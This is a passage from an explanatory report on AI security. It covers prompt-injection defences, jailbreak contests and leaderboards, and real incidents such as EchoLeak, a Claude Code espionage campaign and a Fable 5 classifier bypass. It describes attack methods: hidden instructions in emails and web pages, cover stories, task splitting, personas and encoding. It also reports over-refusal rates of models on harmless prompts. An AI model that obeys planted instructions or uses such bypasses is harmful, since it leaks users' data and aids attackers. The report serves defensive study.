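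Strict rules can also make the agent less useful. A company would most want them for payments, but bills usually contain account details from outside the company. A rule against paying accounts named in outside text would delay many ordinary payments until the user approved them. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, observe that systems which track information in this way often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions closely.

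Injected text can change what an agent tells the user without causing any forbidden action, and CaMeL does not prevent this. If a stranger's email instructs the quarantined model to describe an invoice as already approved, the user may read that false statement in a summary and act on it. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly warn in the AgentDojo paper that isolating tools cannot stop text in a hotel listing from leading a model to recommend that hotel.

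The protection also depends on the rules a company writes. If the assistant may email any address in the contacts list and can add contacts from incoming mail, an attacker could get their own address onto the list. Stricter rules require users to approve more actions, and Willison fears that users will start agreeing without looking. A user could then approve sending the contract to an attacker.

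Labels can also be wrong. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the request may include text pasted from a malicious website. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed version of FIDES, a similar system, treats a value as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

Information can also leak without any text leaving the system. Suppose a program opens a certain web page only if a private document mentions a merger. Whoever runs the page can learn about the merger from the visit alone. The paper that introduced CaMeL demonstrates leaks of this general kind.

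CaMeL applies its rules to one action at a time, just before the agent takes it, using the information available then. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. Their software can require, for example, that an agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval. Because it treats loops cautiously, it may reject some safe programs. *SPA* (2026) extends protection to agents that keep data between requests, because an attack stored during one task might take effect during another.

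### Testing the restrictions

CaMeL was tested on AgentDojo's standard attacks, which existed before it did, so its score comes from a static test. Narisetty and colleagues think it is too early to be confident in such systems, because defences based on training had also looked strong in static tests.

Researchers ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model helps to write. Their agent used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack tailored to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tried only one handmade attack template and did not use gradients to optimise it.

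The objection applies less to CaMeL's central guarantee, because the design already assumes that an attacker may control everything the quarantined model returns. Writing a cleverer message therefore gives the attacker no extra access to the plan. Adaptive tests would be more useful on the parts where the guarantee could fail, such as the rules, the labels and users' approvals.

### Building agents for narrower jobs

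*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give up some flexibility. Each is meant to stop text from an untrusted source from triggering a harmful action. These designs may suit a company that doesn't need an assistant that can attempt any task.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
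|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The choice of a listed action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | The content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
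| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads outside text | The information passed to a planned action |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the system processes outside text, as in CaMeL | The content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | The first step, such as a database search |

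Suppose the office assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can trick that model into including a malicious file, but cannot make the assistant send other files to a stranger. The attacker could also have got a file included by submitting a real invoice.

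*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define security in terms of what an attacker gains from an injection beyond what a genuine request would have given them. This avoids blaming the defence for information that the agent would have given anyone who asked, though the agent may still have been wrong to reveal it.

Meta published a simpler guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, in autumn 2025, and Willison's *Prompt injection* series covered it that November. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it reads untrustworthy text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three, so a person would have to supervise it. The rule is easy to apply, but an agent with only two of the properties is not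 always safe. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can send email may send spam, even if it has no private data to steal.

Developers have put similar restrictions into products. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asks for the user's approval before consequential actions such as purchases. In December 2025 Google described protections for the agent in its Chrome browser that limit which websites it can use for a task and have a second model check each proposed action without reading the page. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts connections to outside systems. Blocking a connection works regardless of what the model has read, but the second model in Chrome could still make mistakes.

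### Whether to rely on the model's resistance

In the NCSC article, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its powers for someone else. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable".

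He therefore advises companies to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. A stranger isn't allowed to forward the company's files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be either. Companies should also log failed tool calls, which may reveal someone refining an attack. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

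David C still recommends marking outside text because it makes attacks harder, but he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on vulnerable databases.

Developers largely accept that training cannot guarantee protection. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They also report that in one coding test, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 63 per cent when the attacker had 100.

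The case for continuing to train models is that fewer successful attacks mean less harm, even without a guarantee that every attack will fail. If training cuts the success rate of a single malicious email from 50 to 5 per cent, it prevents nine-tenths of the thefts by attackers who try once. Wallace and colleagues expected more training data to bring further improvement, and they described limits on the agent's actions as complementary to training. Training also leaves the agent more useful than such limits do, because an assistant that must plan everything in advance can't read a customer's complaint and then decide what to do about it.

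The NCSC has the stronger argument about actions such as sending files or money. An attacker can keep sending emails until one works, but a permission limit can often rule out the theft, and the company can estimate the limit's drawbacks in advance. The limit doesn't protect a user who only wants a summary of a stranger's email. In that case, the company has to rely on the model's training and on the user opening the original before acting on anything important.

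## What contests and independent tests find

A company that has to rely partly on a model's own resistance to attack needs to know which model resists best. Developers' own figures are a poor basis for comparison because each developer chooses its own attacks, graders and number of attempts. Outside testers can run the same attacks on every model and recruit far more attackers than a developer employs. They also lose nothing if a safeguard fails.

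The independence of outside testers has limits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from publishing the jailbreaks they find. Many outside testers therefore work by arrangement with the companies whose models they test. Gleave himself runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

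### A month of attacks on 22 models

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a public contest in which people attacked AI agents for $171,800 in prizes. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built with 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

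The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and rules for the agent to follow. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and entrants had to get it to reveal another patient's record. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and experts could review its decisions on appeal.

Entrants could type their attack to the agent or hide it in something the agent would read, such as a log file. Only the hidden kind is prompt injection as this report has used the term so far.

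| Aim of the attack | Success when typed | Success when hidden in outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Pursue an aim that conflicts with the rules | 7.0% | No figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden instructions were almost nine times as likely as typed ones to make an agent take a forbidden action. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that models have trouble separating instructions from material they are only meant to read.

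These are percentages of sessions. The success rate over all sessions was 12.7 per cent, but the 62,000 successes were only 3.4 per cent of the 1.8 million attempts, presumably because entrants often tried several times in one session. Two tests can therefore give very different rates for the same attacks if one counts sessions and the other counts messages. Models in the same contest can also face different conditions. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after entrants had had weeks of practice, which may have inflated its rate.

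Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of tasks with one attempt per task, and most broke them in nearly all tasks with ten attempts. These rates apply to an attacker who starts with proven attacks, which is a big advantage but a realistic one, because attackers share what works. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones.

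The models date from spring 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. A more lasting result is that a model's ability was a poor guide to its robustness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' robustness to the contest's attacks with their scores on a set of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

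### How many hours an expert needs

The Institute also measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By the December 2025 report, they had found one in every system they tested.

The time they needed varied widely. For one leading system, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, getting the same result took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers report. However, this comparison covers only two systems, and the Institute warns that some other recent systems still fell to basic public jailbreaks. Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects, and the experts often found it much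 easier to get harmful answers about other subjects, even from the same model.

The newest figures are from spring 2026, when the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

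OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of the same document. OpenAI says it fixed the attacks the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

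Six or seven hours of expert work is a small obstacle for a government or a criminal gang. It is a much larger one for a novice, who the Institute expects would need far longer. But whoever finds a jailbreak only has to do the work once, and can then share the jailbreak with people who could never have written it. How much protection those hours of work provide therefore depends on how soon the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak.

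### Fifteen hundred attacks on each model

Expert testing is slow, and its results depend on who does it. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a more mechanical test that it can repeat on each new model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke down jailbreaks from papers, code repositories and online forums into 67 techniques, a few of which they had developed themselves. Some wrap the request in a story or a document, some add a persona or a false claim of authority, and others encode the text. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker put together another 500.

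The researchers used language models to generate 360 harmful requests, half of which outside experts then reviewed. There were 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
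2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent, or 54 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
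| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had none. The gap between companies is far too large to be due to chance. If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another model.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what anyone would actually spend. They also come only from the random search, and an experienced attacker would need far fewer attempts than they imply. Against Grok, 6.3 per cent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the guided ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 1.8 and 46 per cent.

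FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the results by claiming that the $58 attack on Grok drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the full results, an attack counted if it was universal in just one domain, and none of the guided attacks was universal in biology against Grok 4.5.

Even that zero in biology is uncertain, because the automated graders were strict. Timm and colleagues compared their grades with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders counted only 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6 per cent of real successes overall and about a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score about 76 per cent overall and about 67 per cent in biology, which is below the bar. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten guided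 attacks did clear the bar in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but the published counts are probably still too low.

The test used only harmful requests, so a model that also refused many harmless ones could still do well. Scale AI's *Fortress*, an earlier benchmark, pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. On its table of mostly older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the lowest risk scores, 12.96 out of 100, but refused 21 per cent of the harmless prompts. Claude 4 Opus had a higher risk score, 24.76, but refused under 2 per cent of them. OpenAI concedes that its stricter cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 can hinder harmless users, and those safeguards may account for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect result.

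Timm and colleagues attribute the two strong results to more than a year of work on several layers of protection, and a figure from OpenAI supports this. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 59 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5 per cent for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which had improved training. Those tests differ from FAR.AI's, but because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused so few requests, the classifiers around it probably account for much of its clean record.

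### What a score of zero means

Suppose a tester draws 1,500 attacks at random from a large collection and none is a universal jailbreak. If a fraction p of the collection are universal jailbreaks, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.2 per cent, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fraction is below about 0.2 per cent.

FAR.AI's test does not fully meet these conditions. One person chose the 500 guided attacks and reused the same favourite techniques, so if one attack failed, the others were likely to fail too. The 1,000 random attacks alone give a limit of about 0.3 per cent. Since these 67 techniques can be combined in 100 million ways, the result is compatible with up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

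The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that the tester sampled. FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. An expert whose attack fails can work out which layer blocked it and adjust the next attempt, which is how the Institute could keep finding jailbreaks in versions of GPT-5.6 before its launch while FAR.AI found none in the released model. The fixes that OpenAI made in between may explain some of the difference. Time also matters, since all four complete successes in Anthropic's week-long challenge came in the last two days.

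Repetition alone helps an attacker, even one who learns nothing. If each attempt has a chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The earlier figure of 63 per cent, for 100 attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success each, assumes that the attempts are independent. Real attempts seldom are, and sending the same failed message 100 times may achieve nothing.

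### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its test together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Under the standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that attackers cannot reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks through any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters on requests and answers, detectors that track the model's internal activity, and monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They also recommend that developers train models to rank their instructions, and that developers test jailbreaks in combination.

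Other developers already use such measures in products, so FAR.AI regards failure as avoidable. It does not treat a pass as proof of security. It suggests governments could make the standard a condition of buying a model, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

The standard is a sensible minimum, but an attack that works on 70 per cent of the requests in a domain falls below its 75 per cent bar and does not count as universal, though it would be very useful to an attacker. Two such attacks that fail on different requests might together work on nearly all of them. Developers could also train their models on the listed techniques until the models pass. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its results so that they could fix the weaknesses, which was responsible but makes the same attacks less informative in later tests. It plans to revise the standard as attacks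 change and to test major new models as they appear. The July results already describe older products, since Google has moved on to Gemini 4 and OpenAI to GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the rankings differ

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the share of cases in which attackers compromised each model within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3 per cent.

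The limit of 15 attacks matters as much as the percentages, because an outsider who can email an office every day can make more than 15 attempts. If every attack on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3 per cent chance of at least one success within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16 per cent for each attack and 14 per cent within 100. The true figure for 100 attacks could be lower if the model fails only in a few situations, or higher if the attacker adapts.

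Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also does business with the companies it ranks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored its 2025 contest, and it developed 12 further safety benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently did not lead to a flattering score there. A partner could still influence which risks the benchmarks cover, which would be harder to notice.

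Google came first in this test, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro had done badly in FAR.AI's. The model had changed between the tests, so the results are only loosely comparable, but even a single model can do well on one and badly on the other because jailbreaks and prompt injections require different defences. In a jailbreak test, the user asks for something dangerous, and a classifier that recognises weapons chemistry can block the answer whatever the wording. In a prompt-injection test, the forbidden action may be ordinary, such as forwarding a file, so a weapons classifier has nothing to detect. The model must instead recognise that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it.

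In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to prompt injection improved without a similar gain in resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 out of 1 for resisting prompt injection through search and other tools, up from 0.697 for GPT-5.4. In the jailbreak tests, which left out the production classifiers, it did about as well as recent predecessors.

The buyer of an email assistant should therefore give more weight to the prompt-injection ranking, and a government worried about weapons should give more weight to the jailbreak ranking. FAR.AI tested each model through its developer's service, with whatever filters the developer had installed, but someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the resistance trained into it and has to add any filters themselves.

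## What incidents in real use show

People who break a model in a contest report it to win the prize, but the public learns of an attack in real use only if someone notices it and publishes it. The best-documented incidents are therefore a poor sample of what attackers do, but they show how safeguards fail in products that people depend on.

### Tay and the difference between learning and repeating

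In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist abuse. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to the AI Incident Database.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted many of its worst tweets because users asked it to repeat a phrase, which required no learning. Tay is still the standard example of data poisoning. Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who apologised, took responsibility for not foreseeing the attack but did not explain how it worked. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay also added the repeated phrases to its vocabulary.

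There is solid evidence that Tay repeated offensive text when users asked it to, but only suggestive evidence that users poisoned what it learned. Some of its offensive replies did not follow a request to repeat anything, which fits poisoning. However, Microsoft had built Tay partly from public data, so those replies could have come from there. Staff may also have been editing Tay's answers by then, since a Washington Post journalist noticed several that were almost identical.

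Microsoft said it had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack. A filter on Tay's posts would have helped whether Tay was learning offensive content from users or just repeating it. The harm was offence to readers and embarrassment for Microsoft. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online for a short time, and it again posted inappropriate messages. Its successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion.

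### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is similar to the office assistant described earlier, answers an employee's questions using their email, files and chats. In early 2025 researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

An outsider sent the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. The victim did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with confidential documents and followed the instructions, putting confidential details into the web address of an image. The victim's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the address and the details in it towards the attacker.

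Microsoft had safeguards at several points along this route. A classifier looked for prompt injections, but it missed the email's instructions because they read as if they were meant for the human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites but overlooked one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but these included Microsoft services that could pass a request on to an outsider. The classifier's failure was specific to AI, but the other two were ordinary software faults, and correcting either would have closed this route however the email was worded.

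EchoLeak would have let a stranger steal data through a widely used product, but nobody has publicly shown that a real attacker used it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published the details in June 2025, and said that no customers had been affected. That statement is some evidence, because Microsoft could search its own records, but an attack made of one email and one image request leaves little to find.

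### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic reported break-ins involving Claude Code, its programming agent. It had noticed suspicious use of the tool two months earlier, and attributed this with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number.

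The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude's refusal training stopped neither tactic. Glukhov and colleagues had already warned about splitting tasks this way, and a similar cover story still worked when LayerX tried one in 2026.

Account monitoring caught the group, but only after some of the break-ins. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. It then expanded its detection and built new classifiers for this kind of activity.

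Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the hacking group's work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. That figure does not measure how much better the group did than it would have with ordinary hacking tools. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account. Several security researchers criticised it for this. Anthropic benefits when its model appears formidable, but it also admitted that its safeguards had failed, so it is unlikely to have invented the campaign outright.

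### How a reported jailbreak took two models offline

In June 2026 a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two commercial models, although nobody had shown that an attacker had used it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it set these classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who got slightly past them would get answers only to requests of that kind.

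Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week by giving it code with known vulnerabilities. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws. Anthropic later said that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

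Late the next afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the public had been without it for about 19 days.

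### The government's case and Anthropic's

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account on X, covered in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner had broken the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Sacks considered any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon to be serious.

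Administration officials made a similar case in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), which reported that the workaround had given access to the model's full cyber abilities. A White House official told Politico, as quoted by the IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source for a further reason, the suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

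Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its conduct. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the jailbreak narrow. The company said the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that withdrawing a model for such a fault would halt new releases across the industry. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had given it 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Another told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

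People without a record of the calls can't settle who refused what. It is easier to judge whether the method gave attackers anything new, because other models can be tested on the same tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

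Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. She argued that defenders need models to find and repair flaws. According to Kahn's account of her review, the method did not unlock Mythos's most worrying ability, which is to find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack without help. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, pointing out that rival models could review code in the same way.

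The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of this argument. A US official said the government ran its own tests (Axios, *How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026), but the public accounts give no results that support the claim about full cyber abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He gave no technical findings either.

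Anthropic's comparison tested only whether weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done on Amazon's examples, which were easy. If the same rewording had worked on harder code, Fable 5 might have found flaws that Haiku would miss. An official told Axios that the government judged other models differently because they had not reached the level of Mythos. That is a coherent reason to worry more about a bypass of Fable 5 than about the same bypass of a weaker model, even if this demonstration was harmless.

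The legal basis was doubtful too. Customers use these models remotely, and export specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the order as an "is informed" requirement, which means officials privately tell one company that it needs a licence. Kessler confirmed that other agencies had done no review and said none was necessary.

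### What changed when Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to a US official, the company's first changes did not satisfy the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the National Security Agency, and it had to make more.

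Moussouris had predicted that the fault "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the specific technique but largely right about the drawback for defenders, since Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99 per cent figure comes from a static test, which does not cover attackers who reword the request again.

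Anthropic also opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks, promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The only damage shown from the affair came from the shutdown, which cut off defenders who had been using the models.

### Attacks found on the live web

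Some investigators have searched for attacks rather than waiting for victims to report them. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that over two months it had found more than 50 hidden instructions from 31 companies, placed behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. These instructions told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

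Google searched a large public archive of web pages and reported in April 2026 that many of the prompt injections it found were pranks, attempts to influence what assistants recommend, or attempts to keep AI systems off a site. The malicious ones were mostly crude, but their number rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

These counts suggest that prompt injection is now a routine nuisance on the web and that skilled attacks there are still uncommon. But finding a hidden instruction on a page is little evidence that any assistant followed it. A scan of public pages also misses email and private documents, which an attacker who wanted a company's files would use.

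Researchers' demonstrations also make incidents harder to count. TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude* describes how a team from the company Hacktron used a flaw in image-processing software to take over an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and reach internal code. The team was taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty, which paid it $6,500. A list of AI incidents might well include the case, although no criminal was involved and no model was manipulated.

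Confirmed cases of poisoning in deployed language models are much harder to find than confirmed cases of prompt injection. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network about a third of the time. Several of them cited the network's pages, so they may have found the claims through a web search while answering rather than learned them in training.

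The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because backdoors are hard to detect. Companies miss even attacks that are much easier to notice. Hacktron's researchers used the same image flaw against several other firms, sending thousands of files that repeatedly crashed the software processing them. They knew of only one company, Shopify, that had noticed.

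## What standards, laws and developers' own rules require

Since 2023, British and American agencies have advised AI developers to take many precautions, such as monitoring their systems' inputs to help detect attacks. Most of this advice is still voluntary, but some of it now has a counterpart in law.

### From guidelines to a European standard

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called protecting AI systems an afterthought. Britain's NCSC used the same word two years later, when it announced the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* and urged developers to build security in from the start. Agencies from 17 other countries joined the British and American ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023). The guidelines are recommendations for four stages: design, development,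 deployment, and operation and maintenance. CISA (2023) stressed that they apply to all AI systems, so they cover simple mail filters as well as advanced chatbots.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* followed on 31 January 2025. It justifies separate rules for AI by citing risks that ordinary software does not have, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The code is voluntary, although it is often worded as if it were mandatory. Its first principle, as reproduced in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, is that a company's security training "shall include AI security content". The training described to Mink and colleagues had lacked such content.

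The UK government wrote the code as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and later a full European Standard, EN 304 223. Companies have to follow a standard only if a law or a contract requires it. A hospital buying an email assistant can now cite the standard in the contract, which is much easier than writing its own security terms.

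### Three requirements in practice

The law firm Reed Smith lists the practices in the 2023 guidelines, most of them in a single line each. Some of these practices take months of work for the company that makes the office assistant.

**Document your data, models and prompts.** For every version of the assistant, the team records where the training data came from, which model it started with, the cryptographic hashes of both, and the exact rules in the prompt. If a supplier admits a year later that someone had poisoned one of its datasets, the team can look up which versions were trained on that dataset and withdraw them. Without these records, it would have to scan the models for a backdoor, which is unreliable.

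Monitoring a system's input requires a log that links each user request to the outside text the assistant read and to the actions that followed. Saving a copy of every email is not enough, because an attack like EchoLeak looks harmless unless someone sees the email and the image request together. The team also has to choose what should raise an alarm, such as a message to a new address just after the assistant has read a stranger's email, and decide who responds. The logs contain private mail, so they need protection too.

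Under a **secure by design approach to updates**, a team treats a major change as a new version, because a new model, new training data or one changed line in the prompt can reopen a weakness it had fixed. The team repeats its security tests, tries the new version on a few customers and keeps the old one ready. If another company supplies the model, the team needs a contract or a technical setting that prevents the supplier from replacing it without notice.

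### The EU AI Act

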